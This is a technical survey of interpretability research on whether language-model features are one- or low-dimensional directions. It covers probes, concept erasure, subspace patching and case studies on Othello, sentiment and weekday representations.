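# One-dimensional and low-dimensional feature directions in language models: the evidence and the explanations

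## What it means for a feature to be a direction

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks compute their outputs, have found that many properties of a text correspond to directions in that space. For example, points for favourable film reviews lie further along one direction than points for hostile ones, and position along another direction corresponds to the latitude of a place mentioned in the text. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis, but the name covers several claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

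### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for each token, called the token's activation at that layer.

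Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. This vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. If one rotated the whole space, and rotated the weights that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no particular reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything by itself, so researchers look for directions instead.

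A three-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) be the direction for positive sentiment and v₂ = (0, 0, 1) the direction for French text, both of length one, and let h = (3, 4, 2) be a token's activation. The projection of h onto v₁ is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 5. The projection onto v₂ is 2. These are the token's values for sentiment and French, and h is exactly 5v₁ + 2v₂. The sentiment value depends on both of the first two coordinates, so it can't be read from either one alone.

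Changing a feature is just as simple. Subtracting 10v₁ from h gives (−3, −4, 2), which changes the sentiment value to −5 and leaves the French value at 2. Most experiments in this field rely on these two operations, reading a feature and changing it. A linear probe reads a feature as a weighted sum of the coordinates, with weights fitted to labelled examples. In steering, researchers add a vector to the activations while the model runs and check whether its output changes.

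The multiples of v₁ form a line, a one-dimensional subspace of the three-dimensional space. The linear combinations of v₁ and v₂ form a plane through the origin, a two-dimensional subspace. The direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) is perpendicular to this plane, so moving an activation along it changes neither reading.

### An activation as a sum of features

The general form of the example is

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

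where each v is the direction of one feature and each f is a number giving how strongly that feature is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used this sum to define a linear representation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, write it with a constant vector b in front, which shifts the point that counts as zero.

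The formula requires only the final step, from feature values to activation, to be linear. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the text, since deciding whether a review is sarcastic, for example, may take many layers of non-linear computation. The rest of the network can also be non-linear. John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, stresses in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that later layers apply non-linear functions to their inputs, so a vector added at one layer may not have a predictable effect on later ones.

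The sum can also have more terms than the space has dimensions. A third feature with the direction v₃ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) overlaps with v₁, so an activation of 5v₁ alone has a dot product of 2.4 with v₃ even though the third feature is absent. Networks may represent more features by allowing small errors of this kind, an arrangement known as superposition.

The least settled term in the formula is "feature". Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They had the third in mind when writing but were not strongly committed to it. Others use the word to mean the basic variables of the algorithm the network runs. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* objects that there may be no unique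 clean algorithm to take them from. The choice of definition matters because a representation can be linear in one set of features and not in another.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, returned to the formula in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and distinguished two claims within it. Composition as addition is the claim that a model represents the presence of a feature by adding that feature's vector, so it represents informal French as the vector for informality plus the vector for French. Intensity as scaling is the claim that the length of the added vector gives the feature's strength, or perhaps the model's confidence in it. If a passage is only probably about Monday, the Monday vector should be shorter. The first claim implies that adding the French vector should have the same effect whatever else the text contains. The second implies that doubling a vector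 should strengthen its effect without changing what kind of effect it is. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reports steering experiments that contradict both claims.

### Linear does not mean one-dimensional

Olah also conceded that the 2022 definition had conflated the idea that each feature is one-dimensional with the idea that features obey addition and scaling. Olah considers the second idea deeper. If some features turn out to need several dimensions, researchers can adapt most interpretability methods, but if addition and scaling fail, they have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights.

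For example, the seven days of the week could sit at equal steps around a unit circle in the plane of v₁ and v₂, starting with Monday on v₁. The circle lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace, but not on any line. When the days are projected onto v₁, Wednesday and Saturday both have the value −0.22, although they are three days apart. Only their projections onto v₂, 0.97 for one and −0.97 for the other, separate them. Projecting onto another line in the plane can give all seven days different values, but still puts some distant days close together. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, reports such weekday circles in real models.

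Whether the circle obeys intensity as scaling depends on what one takes the feature to be. If each day is a point on the circle, scaling works. Points on the ray from the origin to Wednesday represent Wednesday at different strengths, and the whole circle shrinks towards the origin as the strength falls. Changing the day then means changing the angle. If the projection onto v₁ is a feature in its own right, scaling fails. The projection is the cosine of an angle, and doubling it gives either the cosine of a different angle or a number too large or too small to be a cosine, not a stronger version of the same feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) raises this difficulty and notes that there is still no consensus on which formulation of the hypothesis is correct.

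### From word vectors to a named hypothesis

The idea is older than the transformer. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that word embeddings, which assign each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, support a kind of arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word, excluding those three, is "queen". If the same offset from "man" to "woman" also leads from "actor" to "actress", the space has a direction for gender.

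The best embeddings soon scored well on a standard benchmark of such analogies. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, suspected that the benchmark made the embeddings look better than they were. It covered only about 15 relations, and two categories about countries and their capitals made up 57% of its semantic questions. They built a test with 40 relations, 50 word pairs for each, and 99,200 questions. Vectors from GloVe, a method that learns from how often words occur near each other, scored 80.4% on the old benchmark and 28.5% on the new one. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe the same drop, starting from a published score of 75% on the easier analogies and ending below 30%.

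Scores for individual relations varied widely around the average. A second set of vectors, which Gladkova and colleagues derived from word counts, scored 71% on regular plurals and 77% on capitals, but 0% on pairs like "player" and "team". They point out that when a score is low, the embedding may not capture the relation well, or it may capture it in a form that a constant offset cannot retrieve. Either way, the success with gender and capitals did not extend to relations in general.

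Another limit of fixed word vectors is that "bad" gets the same vector in every sentence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the reply "Not too bad actually" as a case where this is misleading. In a transformer, the activation at "bad" depends on the words before it, so directions might also represent properties that no single word has, such as the truth of a statement.

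The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" goes back to 1976, when psychologists used it for the idea that people place numbers along an imaginary line. Lee and colleagues credit *Toy Models of Superposition* with popularizing it in machine learning. They searched Google Scholar and found 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

### The strong form and the weak form

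As the phrase "networks represent features as directions" spread, its meaning loosened. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a strong form, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, that some are. Smith thought the weak form was well supported but the strong form was speculative, because finding many features that are directions does not show that all features are.

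In a later review, posted in the comments on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title. In another comment, Smith granted that the evidence for the weak form, taken literally, shows only that at least one thing is a direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, similarly treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law.

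One good counterexample would refute the strong form, but the weekday circle counts against it only if "direction" means a single line. On Olah's reading, the circle can still be a linear feature with two dimensions. Someone who insists on single lines can instead call its two coordinates two features.

The weak form is far harder to refute, because if an experiment finds a feature that no direction captures, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues make this their main complaint, and add that supporting results do not accumulate. A direction for one feature is no evidence of a direction for the next, and there is no end to the features that can be finely distinguished. A result about one model also need not hold for its successor, which has different training data and perhaps a different architecture. Most papers that invoke the hypothesis rely on this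 weak form, often only to justify using a linear method.

### What a testable claim has to name

Lee and colleagues propose asking whether the hypothesis holds in a specific case, rather than whether it is true in general. For each claim, a researcher must name the model, where in the model they read the activation (usually a layer), the feature, and the dataset.

Each of the four can change the answer. The best example for the feature is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, where whether the representation seems linear depends on how the feature is defined. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes on the same network that distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99% accuracy at the fourth layer. Even a feature with a familiar name can shift between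 studies: one paper on "gender" tests whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", while another looks at gender bias in sentences about nurses. The layer matters because the mathematical proofs that linear structure should arise apply to a model's last layer, so they alone don't justify using a linear probe in a middle layer.

A claim must also specify whether it is about formation or use. A claim about formation is that the model turns text into activations from which the feature can be read linearly. This means that some matrix W and vector b exist such that Wh + b predicts the feature's value from the activation h, with an average error over the dataset no larger than a tolerance fixed beforehand. A claim about use is that altering the feature in the activation changes the model's output as changing the text itself in that respect would. The first claim does not imply the second, because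 a probe can succeed on information that the rest of the network does not use.

This improves on the slogan, but much depends on the tolerance. If 60% accuracy were enough, reading the Othello board in terms of black and white would also count as linear.

The two types of claim also involve different mathematical objects, which are easy to confuse. A probe is a set of weights for reading a feature, and a steering vector is a displacement for writing one. Software stores both as lists of the same length, but Yao and colleagues show why they are not the same kind of object. Consider v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) again, in a layer of plain word embeddings. If we double the first coordinate of every embedding and halve the weights that read it, the network computes exactly what it did before. The displacement for sentiment is now (1.2, 0.8, 0), but the probe that returns the old readings is (0.3, 0.8, 0),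 and the two point about 36 degrees apart. The angle between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends on a choice of scale that papers seldom state. Yao and colleagues want every study to state which kind of object it means and under which changes of coordinates its conclusion still holds.

Neither proposal specifies how many dimensions a feature has. The matrix W in the definition by Lee and colleagues may have one row or several, so both one-dimensional and two-dimensional features can satisfy the definition.

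## How the number of dimensions of a feature is measured

Published estimates of how many dimensions gender has in word embeddings range from one to hundreds, and much of that range comes from differences between the methods. Some methods can only return a low number, while others return a high number even when removing one direction would be enough to remove the feature. A low estimate is therefore evidence that a feature has few dimensions only if the method could have returned a higher one.

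### Difference of means

The simplest method starts from activations at one layer and a yes-or-no label for each input. It takes the average activation of each class and subtracts one from the other:

d = (mean of h with the feature) − (mean of h without it)

Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector u. Each activation h gets the score s = (h − μ) · u, where μ is the mean of all the activations, and a threshold on s sorts the inputs into two classes. The method outputs the direction u and the accuracy of this classification.

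Subtracting the mean activations of two groups of examples gives a single direction whatever the data look like. Even if a researcher splits a dataset in half at random, the halves will have slightly different means. Individual examples can vary in how well they agree with the resulting direction, and poor agreement can be evidence against a single direction. Braun checked this agreement for steering vectors in Llama 2-7B-Chat, on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question gives its own difference vector, computed from the activations for its two answers. Steering with the average vector was more reliable on datasets where the individual vectors pointed in similar directions, and where the average direction separated the two kinds of answer well. Braun's explanation for the failures is that a single direction approximates some behaviours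 poorly.

### Linear probes

A probe learns its direction from the labels. For a yes-or-no feature, the usual choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of "yes" as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

and adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the training examples. The weights can differ from the difference of means, because a probe can use one coordinate to cancel noise in another. With k classes, a probe has k rows of weights, one per class. Adding the same vector to every row leaves the probabilities unchanged, so at most k − 1 independent directions matter.

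*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared the difference of means with a linear probe on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers and 1,024-dimensional activations. The dataset had 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. At layer 18, the difference of means classified held-out examples with 99.75% accuracy, and a probe with all 1,024 weights did no better. Nabi infers that the other 1,023 dimensions add essentially nothing. But the experiment could not have revealed a second dimension, because the probe also reduces each activation to one number, w · h + b, so its 1,024 weights define a single direction.

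Nabi's controls are more informative. A linear probe with 1,024 weights can usually fit any labelling of 400 training examples perfectly, so only its accuracy on held-out examples counts. A probe trained on random labels scored 48.75% on those, about chance. In an earlier version of the dataset, prompt length alone identified the class about 96.5% of the time. After Nabi matched the lengths, that fell to 65%, but a classifier given only the words in each prompt still reached 96%. The direction may therefore reflect differences in vocabulary more than the difference between reasoning and recall. Further training by reinforcement learning also changed the direction. The new difference of means had an average cosine of only 0.45 with the old one, though a refitted probe still separated the groups perfectly.

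### Principal components and the limit set by the classes

Principal component analysis needs no labels. It computes the covariance matrix of the activations, the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ, and finds the matrix's eigenvectors, which are the orthogonal directions of greatest variance. The eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … give the variance along each, so the first m components hold the share

(λ₁ + … + λₘ) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

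One measure of a feature's dimension is the smallest number of principal components that together explain more than a chosen share of the variance in the activations, such as 90%. The threshold is arbitrary, and the components may not correspond to the feature of interest. The first might reflect prompt length, for instance. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that in GPT-2 small, the days of the week form a circle in the second and third components of a group of directions found by a sparse autoencoder (a tool for finding directions without labels). The first component tracks how strongly the feature is present, which sets the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. Representing the day alone takes two dimensions, and including the feature's strength adds a third.

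One way to count only the dimensions related to a feature is to average the activations for each of its values and analyse only the averages. For example, the averages for the seven weekdays add up to zero after centring, so any six determine the seventh, and together they span at most six dimensions. In general, k averages span at most k − 1 dimensions. A yes-or-no feature has only two averages, which span at most one dimension, so this method can't distinguish a simple yes-or-no feature from a complicated one.

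The means for the seven weekdays can span up to six dimensions, so finding that they span fewer is informative. The first two principal components would hold all of the variance if the means formed a circle, but only a third of it if the means were all equally far from one another, since the six eigenvalues would then be equal. Real data will fall between these two cases, and noise raises the measured number of dimensions when each mean is taken over only a few examples.

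### Erasing a feature and testing what remains

Another approach is to remove directions until a linear classifier can no longer predict the feature, then count the directions removed. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes directions in rounds. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the feature, then removes the component of every vector along the classifier's weights. For a unit weight vector w, this replaces h with h − (w · h)w. The next round trains a new classifier on the resulting vectors, and the process stops when the classifier does no better than guessing the most common class.

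"Null It Out" repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict gender from GloVe embeddings, then removes the direction the classifier used. It uses the 7,500 words furthest towards "he", the 7,500 furthest towards "she", and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two genders apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. The paper concludes that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace, which is surprising because the labels came from each word's position along one line, from "he" to "she".

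The number of INLP rounds turned out to be a poor measure of how many dimensions a feature has. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments but removed the difference of means instead. One projection had the same effect as 10 to 15 INLP projections. INLP had seemed better on some tests of the embeddings' quality and bias, but adding random projections after the targeted one produced the same improvements, so most of INLP's extra directions were not specific to gender.

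A two-dimensional example shows how the extra rounds arise. Suppose the means of two classes differ by (1, 0), and the noise in the two coordinates is correlated. A classifier might then use weights proportional to (1, −0.5), so that the second coordinate cancels some of the noise in the first. After that direction is removed, the means still differ by (0.2, 0.4), so a classifier trained in a second round finds another direction to remove. Removing (1, 0) would have made the means equal in one round.

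*LEACE* (2023) proves why equalizing the means is enough. With any convex loss, such as the usual loss for logistic regression, a linear predictor's average loss on the real activations is never lower than its loss on the class means alone. If all the means coincide, no linear predictor beats a constant guess, and the paper proves the converse too. The method it introduces, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the smallest average change to the activations that achieves this:

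r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here W rescales the space so that the activations have equal variance in every direction, P projects onto the directions that covary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The number of dimensions removed is the rank of the covariance matrix between activations and labels. On 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, in the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and afterwards a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

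The 17 follows from the number of labels, 18 − 1, so it isn't a discovery about grammar. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point for yes-or-no concepts, where LEACE removes at most one direction. The format of the labels can also determine the result. LEACE accepts numerical labels if the predictor minimizes squared error. If a researcher numbers the weekdays 1 to 7, LEACE removes at most one dimension. It removes up to two if each day has two coordinates on a circle, and up to six if each day has its own yes-or-no label, so the same activations can give three different results.

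Information about a feature can remain even after successful erasure. After INLP had reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to chance, a small non-linear network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. Even a linear score can retain some information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that two groups with equal means may still rank differently along a direction. Erasure finds the directions along which the class averages differ, so it can miss other ways a feature affects the activations.

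### Readable does not mean used

The methods described so far measure what a researcher can read from the activations, which may not be what later layers use. For example, when Mistral 7B processes a question such as "Two days from Monday is", the circle of weekdays is still clearly visible in the first two principal components at the word "Monday" in layer 30. But by about layers 15 to 17, the model has already copied the day to the final token, where it produces the answer. Engels and colleagues found that changing the circle at "Monday" loses its effect around those layers, so the information still readable there at layer 30 is mostly unused.

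Ablation tests whether the model needs a feature. The researcher removes the feature, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much worse the output gets. *LEACE* reports this test for parts of speech in BERT, one layer at a time. Erasure did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11, whereas linear probes for the same feature do best at earlier layers. Erasure with INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but it removed hundreds of dimensions, so it is hard to say what caused the damage.

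Almost any damage to a network makes it worse, so an erasure test needs a control that removes a random subspace of the same dimension. In LLaMA 7B, removing linear part-of-speech information at every layer raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model depends on something in the erased directions. How much it depends on them is less certain, because an older erasure method that ignores correlations between features raised the error to 3.24.

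In patching, the researcher copies the feature's value in some subspace from another input instead of deleting it. This tests whether the value in that subspace is enough to change the answer.

### Patching a subspace of chosen size

Suppose the model has activation h₁ on one input and h₂ on another. If the k columns of a matrix P are orthogonal unit vectors, patching their subspace replaces h₁ with

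h₁ + PPᵀ(h₂ − h₁)

and leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace as it was. The model then runs on from there. The difficulty is choosing P.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which subspace to patch. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might implement and picks one of its variables. DAS takes the network's activations on two inputs, rotates both, copies k of the rotated coordinates from the second to the first, and rotates the result back. It trains the rotation by gradient descent so that the network's output on the first input matches what the algorithm would output if the chosen variable took its value from the second input. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of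 patches after which the two outputs match.

Their small example is a network with two neurons that computes "p and q". It rotates the input (p, q) by 20 degrees and answers "true" if the neurons add up to more than 1.8. On the input (0, 1), the neurons have the values −0.34 and 0.94. Switching p to true should change the answer to "true", but copying the first neuron's value from the input (1, 1), which is 0.60, only raises the sum to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88 and the right answer, because p is represented along a single direction that combines both neurons.

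In DAS, the number of dimensions of the subspace, k, is fixed before the search, so measuring a feature's dimension requires repeating the search with different values of k. *Boundless DAS*, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), instead learns the size of the subspace during training.

A one-dimensional patch (k = 1) can also succeed because of the task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) implies this for tasks with only two possible answers. Just before the output, the difference between the two answers' scores depends almost entirely on one direction, the readout direction. Patching along it has, to a first approximation, the same effect as patching the whole activation, however many dimensions the two activations differ in. A one-dimensional patch can therefore succeed there even if the feature needs five dimensions. Using more possible answers or patching an earlier layer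 makes the test harder to pass.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a subspace patch can succeed by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. Their simplest case is a network with three hidden units that copies its input. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit passes the input to the output. The first has no influence on the output. The second could influence it but is always zero, and they call such a direction dormant.

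Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which excludes the third unit, changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been changed to 5. The patch takes the difference between the inputs in the first unit and adds part of it to the second.

They looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The correct next word is "Mary". The feature was which name comes first. They trained one DAS direction in the layer-8 MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have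 no effect on anything later. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the preference disappears on average, and above 100% it reverses.

| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

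(In the residual stream no direction is strictly disconnected, so they removed the part that three attention heads important for this task do not read.)

The MLP direction worked mainly because of a component that can't affect the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP activation did not work at all. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues tested on names, objects and sentence templates kept out of training, so memorized sentences alone don't explain the MLP result. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions are easy to find.

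In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, objected to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a valid direction can also have a disconnected part. In the three-unit network, they removed that part from the direction of the third unit, which actually carries the signal. The patch then gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

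The result of this calculation depends on the length of the remaining vector, which Wu and colleagues did not rescale to one, although the patching formula requires it. According to a footnote, rescaling would make the loss larger, but with rescaling the output is 5, and the third unit passes the test. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because the network has a single output and removing the disconnected part leaves every direction pointing the same way. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

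Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything because the model gets the task right more than 90% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part that consistently supplies almost half of the shift matters even if it can't change the answer alone. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues make the fair point that such a direction need not represent anything general.

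The two groups disagree more about what to call the measurements than about the measurements themselves. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they also got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Neither group thinks the layer-8 MLP represents the order of the names in one dimension, so a 46.7% shift from a learned direction is not enough to establish a one-dimensional representation.

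Tanyel and Ayvaz explain when such excesses occur. If one splits an activation into perpendicular parts and patches each separately, the changes in the output sum, to a first approximation, to the change from patching the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect has the opposite sign. For example, let the activations for two inputs differ by (1, 0), and let the output be the sum of the two coordinates. Patching the whole activation changes the output by 1, but patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, because this patch also changes the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) changes the output by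 0.5, as in the three-unit illusion.

Training that rewards a larger effect favours directions that change the output more than the whole activation does. For film-review sentiment in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) changed the output three times as much as patching the whole final activation. Across fourteen models, changing only the training objective, so that it targeted the whole activation's effect, removed most of the excess at the final activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore propose comparing every learned patch with the whole-activation patch at the same place. By that standard, the effect of even Makelov and colleagues' successful direction is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole activation.

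### Weekdays: two dimensions out of a possible six

The weekday experiment by Engels and colleagues combines several of these methods. They made 49 prompts from seven days and seven durations. Activations in Mistral 7B have 4,096 coordinates, so a linear map from all of them could send 49 points almost anywhere. To limit this, they kept the first five principal components and fitted a linear map from those to the points (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7), where a is the number of the day.

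A linear map could fit the days to a circle well even if they occupied more than two dimensions. If the seven days' means spanned all six possible dimensions, some linear map would send them to a perfect circle in any order, even one that began Monday, Thursday, Tuesday. If the means were spread evenly over only five dimensions, the best map would still capture five-sixths of the variance of a randomly ordered circle, on average. Fitting circles to shuffled orders of the days would show how much of the fit comes from the map's flexibility.

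The patching experiment is a better test. It moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts, so later layers had only two dimensions from which to identify the day. If the days were instead evenly spread over six dimensions and later layers read each day along its own direction, the patch would produce, on average, a third of the difference in answer scores that replacing the whole activation produces. In the early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the patch produced almost all of that difference. The plane was fitted to the activations rather than to the model's answers, so it was not optimized to make the effect larger.

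The two-dimensional patch usually did better than copying all five principal components, but the comparison isn't fair, because the five-component patch left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other traces of the original day. A more exact way to measure the number of dimensions would be to patch one, two, three and more dimensions, average out the rest of the activation each time, and see where the effect stops growing.

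## Features found along a single line

A single direction seems to be enough for many features, although weekdays need at least two dimensions. Researchers have reported such directions for the state of a board game, the sentiment of a text, places, dates, emotions and the character that a chatbot plays. In most of these cases, the direction predicts the feature well on new data. Fewer studies also show that changing the activation along the direction changes the model's output, and even fewer compare one dimension with two or three.

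### The Othello board

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced OthelloGPT, which was trained without any information about the board or the rules. Non-linear probes recovered what was on each square, but linear probes did badly, so the network seemed to store the board in a non-linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, obtained the 99% accuracy described earlier by changing the labels from "black", "white" or "empty" to "mine" (the player about to move), "yours" or "empty". Even at the first layer, these linear probes were right 90.9% of the time on held-out games. The 62–75% accuracy for black and white is even weaker than it looks, because always guessing the most common state of a square at that point in the game is right 61.8% of the time.

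Simple algebra explains the gap. Let m be 1 if a stone belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The stone's colour is then m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of m and t, and no weighted sum separates the cases where their product is 1 from the cases where it is −1. So a linear probe can fail to read the colour even if m and t are each perfectly represented by a direction. A non-linear probe can compute the product, and the non-linear probes for colour reached 98.7%.

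Nanda and colleagues give another example of how linearity depends on the choice of feature. If a neuron's value is the square of the distance between two objects, it is a non-linear representation of distance but a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation.

They also tested whether the network uses these directions. In each of 1,000 positions, they changed one square by adding a probe direction to the residual stream, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Flipping a stone reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 from an earlier method that needed repeated optimization with a non-linear probe. Removing a stone reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. This is unusually good causal evidence because the network has to get a whole set of legal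 moves right, not just choose between two answers.

Only the contrast between "mine" and "yours" is one-dimensional, though. Adding the third label, "empty", means each square needs up to two independent directions, except the four central squares, which are never empty and need only one. The whole board can therefore take up 124 of the network's 512 dimensions. The network can also predict moves without the full board, since late in the game it often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the full board right.

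*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost identical accuracies, from 90.8% to 99.5%, and its linear probes succeeded even on a one-layer version. The result is well supported for Othello, but a network with a vocabulary of 60 moves may be a poor guide to language models.

### Sentiment: from GPT-2 to Qwen3

Sentiment is a messier feature because no set of rules gives the right answer. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for it in GPT-2 Small and two models from Pythia, a family of small open models. They fitted directions to short, templated film reviews using five methods, including difference of means, logistic regression and distributed alignment search (DAS). In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the five methods found roughly the same line. Their directions had cosines between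 0.73 and 0.99 with one another and below 0.03 with a random direction.

How much a model's behaviour depends on a single sentiment direction varies with the test. In one test on Pythia 1.4B, researchers replaced the value along that direction in one review with the value from a review of opposite sentiment, then measured how much the model's preference between a positive and a negative answer changed. A score of 100% means the preference changed as much as it would if the whole review were switched.

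| Subspace patched in Pythia 1.4B | Template reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, found by DAS | 109.8% | 47.0% |
| Two dimensions, found by DAS | 110.4% | 42.8% |
| Three dimensions, found by DAS | 110.2% | 35.9% |
| Difference of means | 73.9% | 27.5% |
| Random direction | 0.4% | 0.1% |

On the template, patching one dimension works as well as patching three. The task has only two kinds of answer, which makes it easier for a one-dimensional patch to pass, but this matters less near the middle of the network, where the directions generalized best when fitted and tested. On real reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of film reviews, patching the same direction has less than half the effect and reverses the answer in 53.5% of pairs. Adding dimensions makes the results on real reviews worse. A plane can contain the original line, so the extra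 dimensions probably fitted peculiarities of the template. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether sentiment in real reviews needs a second dimension that the template doesn't involve.

Tigges and colleagues ran two other experiments to measure how much a model's handling of sentiment depends on a single direction. When they patched the sentiment direction in GPT-2 Small at the adjective and verb of each template review, the model's preference for the right answer fell by 54.8%. Patching all dimensions at the same places lowered it by 75%, so the single direction accounted for about 73% of the full effect. In Pythia 2.8B, they removed the sentiment direction at every token and layer, using real reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions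 changed the results by less than 1%.

Removing the direction only at commas caused an 18-point drop, almost half the drop from removing it everywhere. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the direction doesn't only represent the sentiment of individual words like "terrible". The model apparently gathers the sentiment of a phrase at the comma and uses it later.

Tigges and colleagues doubt that the sentiment direction they found, y, is a single universal one. It might be the main component of several more specific directions. They also found a direction, x, for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. Positive words lie along x + y and negative words along x − y. One can describe this plane with axes for sentiment and emotional charge, or with axes for positivity and negativity. The data fit both descriptions equally well, but sentiment is one-dimensional only in the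 first.

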